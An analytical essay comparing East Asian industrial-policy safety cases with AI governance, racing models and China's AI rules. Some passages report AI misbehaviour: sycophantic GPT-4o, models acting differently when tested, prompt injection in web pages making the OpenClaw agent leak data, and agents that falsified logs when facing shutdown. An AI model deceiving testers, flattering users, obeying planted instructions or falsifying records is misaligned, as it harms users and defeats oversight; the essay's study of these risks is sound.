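Inspectors could stop bad sewing machines from being shipped, but they couldn't design better ones. For that, Japanese firms drew on statistical quality control, a method from the United States. It involves measuring samples throughout production and adjusting the machinery when the measurements start to drift, instead of sorting out defective goods at the end. The method's most famous teacher was the American statistician W. Edwards Deming.

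Governments helped bring the method to Japan. In 1948 a Japanese economic planning board asked the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers (JUSE), the private body that later promoted quality circles, to study it. According to Sato, American occupation officials wanted Japan to export more and thought its goods had to improve first, so they appointed Deming to teach there. He arrived in 1950 at JUSE's invitation. The next year, people connected with JUSE created a Deming Prize for companies and individuals. The head of a trade ministry agency chaired the committee that judged companies, although, according to JUSE's *Prof. Ishikawa and Quality Control*, two professors managed it.

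Companies made the decisions that mattered most. The World Bank says Deming and his colleague Joseph Juran lectured to the chief executives of Japan's largest groups, while their audiences in the United States were mostly engineers and quality control managers. Nissan decided to compete for the Deming Prize in 1959, when Japan was opening its market to imports and Nissan was starting to export seriously to America. Bridgestone, the tire maker, adopted company-wide quality control in 1964 because its president wanted to unify the firm. The Nissan and Bridgestone accounts come from tributes to Kaoru Ishikawa, the engineer who led much of the movement, so they are generous to him. But the executives who wrote them write about customers and competitors, and hardly mention the ministry.

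The state therefore helped, but its role was limited. It set a minimum standard for exporters, helped makers agree on parts and paid some attention to who was teaching the new methods. Foreign buyers supplied most of the pressure to exceed the minimum. Ishikawa seems to have distrusted official rewards. He told the manager in charge of Nissan's campaign that the company had better not bother if its aim was to win the prize.

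In 1980 the trade ministry put Ishikawa in charge of a committee on quality assurance at nuclear power plants. JUSE credits him with improving the plants' availability, the share of time they could run. During the same period, TEPCO was hiding cracks in its reactors. A utility notices every hour that a reactor is out of service, but it can keep running one with a concealed crack for years.

### Poisoned fish at Minamata

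Minamata is a town on the coast of Kyushu, in southern Japan. A private company there, Chisso, used mercury as a catalyst to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient for plastics and other chemicals. Some of the mercury turned into methylmercury, which attacks the brain. The factory released it into the bay with its wastewater, fish absorbed it, and people ate the fish.

On May 1, 1956, the head of Chisso's factory hospital reported an epidemic of an unknown brain disease to the local health office. By November, researchers at Kumamoto University suspected that fish and shellfish from the bay carried a poison. The following year, the prefecture asked the health ministry whether it could use the 1947 Food Sanitation Law to ban the catch. The ministry said no, because there was no clear evidence that *all* the fish in the bay were poisonous.

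In 1959 the university team identified organic mercury as the cause. That October the hospital director fed the factory's wastewater to a cat, which developed the disease, and Chisso kept the result secret. In November a health ministry expert panel also concluded that organic mercury was the cause. The minister of international trade and industry, Hayato Ikeda, objected that it was too early to blame Chisso, and the government disbanded the panel. Chisso was then the main supplier of a chemical needed to make soft plastics. Ikeda became prime minister the next year and launched the Income-Doubling Plan.

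The trade ministry did have influence over Chisso, and had just pressed it to move a wastewater outlet and finish a treatment plant sooner. Chisso opened the plant in December, but the equipment wasn't designed to remove dissolved methylmercury. The discharges continued for more than eight years, until Chisso switched to a newer process in May 1968. The government officially named the company as the cause that September. Officials eventually certified more than 2,200 victims around the bay, and tens of thousands of other people have received some compensation. In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state should have used its powers over water pollution by the end of 1959.

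Amsden's kind of discipline would not have helped. The firm that was deciding whether to pay for tests might bear only $10 million of the $100 million loss, with the other $90 million falling on neighbors who never sue. The tests would then save the firm only $800,000 on average, so it wouldn't spend $4 million on them even if a bailout were impossible. Strict targets can make this worse, because a firm that has to export more or lose its loans will look for savings wherever nobody is checking.

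Private industry did the same thing in a country with no developmental state. Between 1962 and 1970, a chemical plant in Dryden, Ontario, put about nine tonnes of mercury into a river system where the people of the Grassy Narrows First Nation fished. The province ordered the plant to stop soon after tests found mercury in the fish. Ontario had the advantage of knowing what had happened at Minamata, but it also had less to lose, because its government hadn't built a national plan around the chemical industry.

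Japan changed course because of people outside the ministries. A second outbreak of the disease appeared in Niigata in 1965, downstream from another company's plant. Between 1967 and 1969, victims in four big pollution cases went to court, which was unusual in Japan, and residents of smoggy cities elected mayors and governors who promised to clean up. In late 1970, before a verdict in any of the four cases, parliament passed or amended 14 pollution laws in a single session. It also deleted a clause requiring environmental protection to be in harmony with economic development. The plaintiffs later won all four cases.

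The state then used industrial policy to reduce pollution, with state lenders offering firms cheap loans for pollution-control equipment. Air quality improved quickly. This is a good argument for state direction once a government has accepted the goal, but the government took 14 years after the doctor's report to accept it. The state also rescued Chisso, keeping it in business with public loans from 1978 because otherwise nobody would have paid the victims.

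Japan and South Korea protected foreign customers before they protected consumers at home. Japan's export inspection law dates from 1957, while UNIDO lists its laws on consumer product safety, chemicals and toxic substances in household goods under 1973. South Korea began inspecting exports in 1962. According to Lee and Kim, the government made the KS mark compulsory in 1977 for products such as electric wires, building materials and pressure vessels to protect the public.

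Both countries had earlier safety rules, and Japan had laws on food, compressed gas and electrical equipment by 1961. But these deal mostly with immediate harm from poisoning, explosions or electric shock, where the cause is usually obvious. Rules also need enforcement. In 1995, when South Korea had been inspecting its exports for more than thirty years, the Sampoong Department Store in Seoul collapsed and killed 502 people. Its owner had turned a planned office building into a store, cut away parts of the columns, added a floor, and bribed city officials to approve changes.

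### Chinese airlines become safe

China neglected airline safety for a while, as one might expect of a state, since plane crashes are much rarer than faulty sewing machines. Crashes killed more than 400 people there between 1992 and 1994, and two more in the spring of 2002 killed over 200. But between a crash in August 2010 and the loss of China Eastern Flight 5735, Chinese airlines flew about 100 million hours without a fatal accident.

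Several changes contributed to this. The Civil Aviation Administration of China once ran the airlines it regulated. The government began separating the two roles in the 1980s and removed the last airlines from the regulator's control in 2002. The regulator modeled its rules closely on American ones. The Federal Aviation Administration advised it, and Boeing and Airbus trained pilots and mechanics. Both manufacturers wanted to sell China thousands of planes, and every crash made that harder.

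The regulator was also willing to punish state-owned airlines. In July 2018, an Air China copilot who was vaping in the cockpit accidentally turned off the air conditioning while trying to switch off a fan. The plane made an emergency descent, and nobody was hurt. The regulator canceled the pilots' licenses and cut Air China's Boeing 737 flying by 10 percent. It acted without waiting for an accident, as rare dangers require. Such harsh penalties could tempt pilots to hide mistakes, but flight recorders make a sudden descent difficult to hide.

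Private ownership can produce the same result. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. Both countries have a hundred years of accident reports to draw on, most of them from abroad, and instruments that record early warnings such as landing too fast. Since others had already worked out why planes crash, China only had to enforce what they knew, and it had foreign partners who would notice if it didn't.

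### Electric cars and the tests that count

When China's central government began subsidizing electric vehicles in 2009, it relied on measures that were easy to fake. In September 2016 the finance ministry named five companies, mostly bus makers, that had wrongly claimed about 1 billion yuan ($150 million). One of them, Gemsea, had obtained registration papers for more than 1,000 vehicles that it hadn't finished building. The ministry demanded the money back, imposed fines and expelled Gemsea from the program. It then withheld the subsidy on most commercial vehicles until they had driven 30,000 kilometers, which is harder to fake than a certificate.

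Officials also began to pay more for cars whose batteries stored more energy per kilogram. This helped drivers, who wanted to go farther on a charge, but it also pushed manufacturers toward nickel-rich batteries, which catch fire more readily. In 2019 the carmaker NIO recalled almost 5,000 cars because of battery fires, and in 2020 the government stopped raising the energy-density requirement. Nobody had cheated this time, but the subsidy rewarded range without accounting for fire risk.

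Three university students died on the night of March 29, 2025, when the Xiaomi SU7 they were traveling in hit a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometers per hour and burned on an expressway in Anhui Province. The car's driver-assistance system had been steering it at 116 kilometers per hour toward a lane closed for roadwork. By Xiaomi's account, the system warned of an obstacle and began to brake, and the driver took over with only a few seconds left. The students' families asked whether the car's doors had opened.

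Officials moved fast after the crash became national news. In April the industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do or test unfinished software on customers. By September, Xiaomi had agreed to recall more than 116,000 SU7s to correct the driver-assistance software, and the ministry had published draft mandatory safety requirements for such systems. A rule issued in early 2026 will require door handles to have a mechanical release, inside and out, from 2027. A new battery standard, which took effect for new models in July 2026, requires that a battery not catch fire or explode when a cell fails in the test. The old standard required a warning five minutes before a battery fire endangered the passengers. Officials had drafted the new standard before the Anhui crash, so publicity about the crash can't explain it.

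American regulators were slower with Tesla, a private company. They opened an investigation of its Autopilot system in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023. But a well-known Chinese businessman also died in August 2021, in a NIO that was using driver assistance, and China did not act firmly until almost four years later, after another widely reported crash.

Most of these rules protect the people who buy the cars. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports that Vice Minister Xin Guobin, setting out the ministry's aims for 2026 to 2030, promised safer and more reliable autonomous driving, better insurance and cheaper repairs so that consumers would buy with confidence. A ministry that wants to sell cars has a stronger reason to protect passengers than pedestrians, though cars that hit pedestrians would soon become hard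 to sell too.

### What kind of fault is misalignment?

These cases suggest that a state acts when someone the state can't ignore notices a harm and knows what caused it. A plane crash meets both conditions within a day. At Minamata, the cause remained in dispute for years, partly because the company and the trade ministry had reasons to dispute it, and the victims were mostly fishing families with little influence. This explanation fits the cases better than the more obvious one, that states force firms to improve what buyers can see and neglect dangers that are rare or fall on other people. The obvious explanation fits export inspection and Minamata, but not Chinese airlines, because crashes are rare, or Japan's cleanup after 1970, because most of its beneficiaries weren't customers of the polluters.

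Users can notice some alignment failures, as they would notice defects in a sewing machine. If an AI agent ignores instructions or deletes files, they will complain, and a government can use methods that worked in East Asia to get the company to fix the problem sooner. It could give priority in public purchasing to models that pass independent tests, as South Korea did for products with the KS mark. It could also examine both a company's finished models and how it develops them.

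Users can also reward a model's faults. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model absurdly flattering. The company later said that it had used users' thumbs-up ratings in training, and that the new version had done well in trials with users, though some of its own testers had felt that something was off. Customers exposed the problem only because the flattery was so crude. A model that flattered people slightly more skillfully might have sold very well.

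The failures that most worry alignment researchers resemble methylmercury pollution in that buyers wouldn't notice them and the cause might be hard to prove afterward. For example, a model might behave well whenever it is tested and differently elsewhere, or help one user harm thousands of strangers. Export discipline does nothing about such faults. Protest and lawsuits worked in Japan, but they come only after people have been hurt.

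Aviation regulators learned to act on warnings, which offers some hope for AI. An AI regulator could require developers to report every case in which a model deceived a tester or got around a restriction, and could penalize a company that ignored one. Foreign testers could do what foreign buyers and Boeing did for aviation, because embarrassing another country's minister wouldn't hurt their careers. But nobody has a hundred years of AI accidents to learn from, so a regulator won't know which warnings matter.

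The government would also need to be willing to carry out its threat to withdraw support. Amsden notes that South Korea usually let at least two firms into each industry it promoted, so when Shinjin failed, another carmaker could run its plants. A government that had put all its money and researchers into one AI developer would have no other developer to take over the data centers.

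## Does a single national program slow the race or speed it up?

The main safety argument for a centralized national program is that a country's only AI developer has no domestic rival to race, although the country also has no replacement if that developer fails. Three American companies that each fear coming second may all cut their testing short, and merging them would remove that fear. The argument is weaker for races between countries, because a government that gathers its best researchers and most of its computing power in one place looks as if it intends to win, and other governments may centralize in response.

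### Teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

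Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, while a larger μ increases safety because skipping precautions helps less when skill decides the race.

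The model also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to decide when to gamble on safety. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes few when a rival is close behind. More teams make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

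A team with no rivals is perfectly safe in this model, but only because the model assumes that complete safety is possible and that the team knows how to achieve it. A real national project could take every precaution it knew and still fail, and it would also have foreign rivals. Suppose two American companies and one Chinese company are racing with an enmity of 0.5, and none of them knows its own capability or its rivals'. The chance of disaster is 33 percent. If the American companies merge and nothing else changes, the chance falls to zero. If the merger alarms China and enmity rises to 1, the chance is 50 percent. The case for a single program therefore depends heavily on how foreign rivals react.

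The model's warning about knowing rivals' progress is less convincing, because its teams choose their safety once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and found instead that being able to hide progress for a while gives each firm more reason to sneak ahead and makes restraint harder to sustain. A race that lasts for years is probably closer to their model, so a secret national project would be a poor way to calm a rival.

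### When subsidies make AI safer

Most governments are more likely to subsidize developers than to merge them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how a government affects safety when it changes the price of computing power. Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Performance is p = BX_p^β, and the odds against a disaster are s = AX_s^α p^(−θ). A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with more computing power. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

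When the developers are identical, making computing power more expensive improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a subsidy lets a developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster double its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 2, that chance falls to about 86 percent, because the more capable system is harder to control and the extra safety spending doesn't fully make up for it. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 91 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models, so a government that subsidizes computing power can't be sure whether it is making disaster more or less likely.

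A subsidy for one developer can also raise or lower the risk of disaster. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely. A very large one makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can put its subsidized computing power into safety. Jensen and colleagues caution that this works only if the developer cares about winning and has no other reason to want powerful AI sooner. A government that wants AI for its army or its economy has such a reason, so it might use the advantage to go faster.

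Choosing a careful developer to subsidize doesn't solve the problem. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, it is better to help a developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks. Helping one that is only somewhat more careful often makes things worse, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model for many sets of values, and they don't claim to have proved them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) names a similar danger in its title. The results suggest that halfhearted support for a national champion is a bad idea, since a subsidy large enough to frighten rivals but too small to make them give up may lead them to cut corners without ending the race.

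A public project might do more for safety by competing slowly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reports that the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed when it has more firms, and that extra resources can make a race safer or more dangerous depending on the number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, says that a government project designed to put safety first could also encourage private competitors to be more careful. This is an argument for adding a cautious public laboratory, not for replacing private ones with a hurried public one.

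### How many people should have to say yes?

Merging developers also changes how many people can release a dangerous system. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organizations in which any one of several people can approve a project with organizations in which all of them must. Organizations that need only one approval accept more bad projects but reject fewer good ones.

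Suppose three independent evaluators each pass an unsafe AI system 20 percent of the time and reject a safe one 10 percent of the time. If one approval is enough for release, the chance that an unsafe system is released is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent. If all three must approve, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. The last column of the table drops the assumption of independence. It assumes that 10 percent of unsafe systems have a fault that none of the three can detect, though each evaluator still passes 20 percent of unsafe systems overall.

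| Who must approve | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems rejected | Unsafe systems released with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 36.8% |
| One central evaluator | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% |

Requiring all three to agree blocks more than a quarter of safe systems, some of which might have saved lives. That could be justified if it cuts the risk of releasing an unsafe system to 0.8 percent. It is much harder to justify with the shared blind spot, which makes such a release almost 13 times as likely while just as many safe systems are blocked.

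Competing labs with no regulator resemble the first row if they all use the same dangerous method, because the most optimistic lab decides for everyone. A national project with one safety office resembles the second row. But either the project or a regulator of private labs could require two of three evaluators to agree. That rule produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single evaluator, even with the blind spot. The evaluators would need different tests and preferably different employers, which is harder to arrange inside one project where everyone has trained with the same colleagues.

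None of these rules binds another country. If a foreign government relies on one evaluator to decide whether to release an equally unsafe system, the chance that at least one of the two countries releases its system is about 21 percent, even if the first country requires all three of its evaluators to agree.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could slow separate companies too. Competition also sometimes improves safety, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

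A single national program could slow the race with China or speed it up. Pooling America's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and a country with a long lead can pause near the end without falling behind. But China might respond by centralizing its own effort, trying harder to steal the American models, or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project until the lead was gone. And a president who had created the project to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause.

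Security is similarly uncertain. One project has fewer systems to guard and could get the best protection the government has, but it would also be a much more attractive target. The original Manhattan Project failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from giving the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a close copy. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort within weeks of Hiroshima, but he was reacting to the bomb itself and would probably have done the same if several American companies had built it.

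Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad, mainly because it would give too much power to a few people. A single project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also work closely with the White House, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover that someone had secretly trained the models to obey a particular person. Checks and balances could help, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

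That is a strong reason to fear a single project, though it concerns tyranny more than accidents. On accidents, the verdict relies on the belief that governments can regulate competing companies well enough, which looks less likely than it did in 2024. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no limit on speed.

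### Manhattan or Apollo

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission proposed centralization as a way to win the race, not to slow it down.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. The paper accepts both assumptions but concludes that the United States should not race.

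If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would have good reason to attack American data centers before a national program finished building it. They would hold back only if they didn't understand the stakes, which contradicts the argument's own assumptions; didn't know about the program, which is implausible for something so large; or thought they could win the race themselves, which would mean that American victory is far from certain. Losing control of a system that can defeat a superpower's army would also be terrible, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it. Even if the program succeeded, the people in charge of it would have more power over other Americans than a democracy can safely allow.

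Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 3, because winning is dangerous, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. A country then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so inspections that raise confidence above that level could end the race. But if racing alone is worth 5, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always better, however trustworthy the rival.

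The argument therefore depends on whether leaders prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. A president who believes American engineers can control whatever they build might prefer to win. Verification could also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest, because a superintelligence project would use the same kinds of chips and data centers as civilian AI, even though they expect the two to look quite different. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage at all. If it wouldn't, there is less danger of a preemptive attack but also less reason for a crash program.

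The Manhattan Project shows how a single national program can outlive its purpose. The United States started it because it feared a German bomb. The German army gave up on building one in 1942, and American investigators found convincing evidence of this in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left soon afterward because he saw no reason to continue, but almost everyone else stayed.

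In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose the Apollo moon program as a better model. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today, but Apollo was civilian and mostly public. Their AI program would spread the technology through schools, hospitals and small businesses, fund technical approaches that companies neglect, expand the electricity supply and invest heavily in safety and security research. They expect a peaceful scientific program to provoke China less than a secret military one.

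They want safety partly because people won't adopt technology they don't trust, but that motive does little to address dangers nobody has noticed. Apollo was also a race with a deadline, since President Kennedy had promised a moon landing before the end of the 1960s. In January 1967, three astronauts died when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns fiercely, and the hatch opened inward and was slow to unlatch.

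Apollo's openness helped after the fire. NASA published a long report, Congress held hearings, and engineers redesigned the capsule. No astronaut flew in an Apollo capsule for 21 months, but NASA still met Kennedy's deadline. Kennedy had also suggested at the United Nations in 1963 that the Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. Nothing came of it, but a public program leaves room for such an offer, which would have been difficult to make about a secret weapon.

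### Can companies slow down by themselves?

A single national program would be less necessary if companies could restrain themselves, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model they sometimes can without government involvement. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, because a disaster would wipe out each firm's future profits. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. But the firms count only their own losses, so they may accept more risk than the public would.

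Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic. The paper models the period from when AI automates programming research until it surpasses human scientists. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Two labs take about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance, and four or five take less than 15 months, with an 81 percent chance. A common rule that set the pace in the labs' joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. If only one lab adopted that pace, its rivals would slow somewhat, but the chance would fall only to 57 percent.

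As in Gan's model of safety research, the 75 percent is an assumption, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. In the model, a merged lab with no rivals would choose the same slow pace as separate labs under the rule, so ending the domestic race doesn't require a merger, let alone nationalization. The hard part is the length of the delay, because if a government would tolerate only 12 extra months, even the best common rule would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

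Anthropic provided a small real test on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

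The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors can keep training. But the forecasters aren't neutral. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want to delay superintelligence until 2040, and almost any voluntary step will look tiny by that standard.

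The delay could matter more if others copied it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable promise to go slower can lead rivals to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by easing off if the prize for winning is large compared with what the losers keep, and by speeding up if it is small. A lab also gives up so little by promising a six-week delay that a competitor may not conclude much from it.

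### Slowing down legally

Even companies that want to slow down together may be afraid to discuss it. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies talk about safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

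The subscribers may find their case hard to prove, because competitors can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything. But an actual agreement would be legally risky. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An AI company that signed a private pact to train more slowly could expect a court to reject a safety defense for the same reason.

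The companies may have more freedom to agree on safety tests. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case. Gan also suggests treating agreements about the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

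Japan tried antitrust exemptions on a large scale. A 1953 change to its antimonopoly law let firms form cartels during recessions or to modernize production, and other laws allowed more cartels for exporters and small businesses. By the mid-1960s, Japan had more than 1,000 legal cartels. MITI also informally arranged output cuts. In a cartel, each firm could reduce production without worrying that its competitors would take its customers, which is the assurance that AI companies lack.

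Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) could pressure firms that defied it. In 1965 it told steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metals refused because it considered its quota unfair. MITI threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave in. The US government would have similar leverage over AI companies if it controlled who could buy the most advanced chips.

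But MITI used cartels mainly to protect profits, at customers' expense. Firms could also go beyond what the ministry permitted. In 1980 a Tokyo court convicted oil companies of fixing prices after the ministry had guided their production for years. The economist Kozo Yamamura argued that cartels encouraged the overcapacity they were meant to reduce. Because officials often based quotas on the size of a firm's plants, each firm had a reason to expand before the next recession.

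An agreement to slow AI could fail if regulators allowed each lab to use a fixed share of its computing power for research. Labs would hurry to build data centers, and research might not slow at all. A limit on the total computing power each lab could use for frontier research would avoid this. The antitrust exemption for the agreement should forbid any discussion of prices, and a public agency should attend the meetings and publish what the labs agreed.

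The agency would also have to watch foreign developers. Japan's steelmakers could cut production together because they had little to fear from imports, but American labs can't be sure that Chinese ones will wait for them. The American companies would take a smaller risk if the agreement had a fixed end date, which the agency could extend if inspections showed that foreign labs had slowed too.

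## What China's state-led AI drive does about safety

The Chinese government plans, funds and licenses AI, but private firms build most of the country's leading models. These firms include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), although funds controlled by several city governments have invested in Zhipu. If one of these companies releases a model with weak safeguards, that is mostly the company's decision, though the government is responsible for the rules and rewards that shaped it.

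Lee (2026) explains in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that different parts of the government also want different things. Control matters most to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, and to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Speed matters more to the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and to the industry ministry. Lee, who works for an American think tank focused on competition with China, adds that the division isn't strict. For instance, the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labeling AI-generated content. All four bodies answer to the same party leadership, so moving safety testers from one to another wouldn't give them the independence that Japan's nuclear regulator gained in 2012.

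### Targets for adoption, promises for safety

China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a report by the Beijing AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, reviews all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds far more about safety than in the previous one. The plan calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the only harms it gives as examples are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, not models that deceive their testers or help someone build a weapon.

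Concordia AI considers general language sensible in a plan that has to stay relevant for five years. That's fair, but officials will probably pay more attention to numbers, and the plan's safety provisions have none comparable to the government's figures for AI adoption and output. The government's AI Plus initiative aims for 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The minister in charge of economic planning has cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce over 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by 2030.

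Adoption came into conflict with safety early in 2026, when OpenClaw became hugely popular in China. OpenClaw is free software that lets an AI model act on a person's computer, for example by reading email and running programs. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the official response. On February 5 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions posed high security risks. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team explained how hidden instructions in a web page could make the software leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's mascot. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

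Officials responded publicly and as quickly as they had recalled the railway signals after the Wenzhou crash, and this time they didn't wait for a disaster. They didn't have to choose between safety and adoption, because they could tell people how to use agents more carefully while the premier was calling for more agents. They would face a much harder test if a fault required them to tell hospitals to stop using agents for a year.

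Research money is difficult to trace because the Five-Year Plan doesn't set a sum for AI safety, but papers are easier to count. Concordia AI's database contains more than 700 technical AI safety papers that Chinese authors published between April 2023 and November 2025, about 22 a month. Some are directly about misalignment. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes one such paper, by researchers from a Beijing university and the state-owned phone company China Mobile. They put ten leading models in situations where an AI agent could finish its task only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, and some agents that expected to be shut down falsified their logs.

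China has capable people working on AI safety, many of them at public institutions, but they and their private-sector colleagues have fewer resources than Americans do. Kyle Chan pointed out in written testimony to the US House committee on China that Chinese AI companies have much less computing power and capital than American ones, partly because of US export controls. A developer short of chips has to divert them from training or serving customers to run safety tests.

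### What a chatbot has to pass

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to assess the model and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a technical standard for the assessment, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, the first of which is content that violates socialist values. It has to put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

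These rules work for their main purpose. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found that the rules restricted what leading models could produce without ruining their ability to answer open-ended questions. The Chinese government can evidently make private companies change how their models behave before release. A supporter of state direction might suggest that officials add dangerous abilities to the test, a possibility Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI discussed in a 2024 talk (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*).

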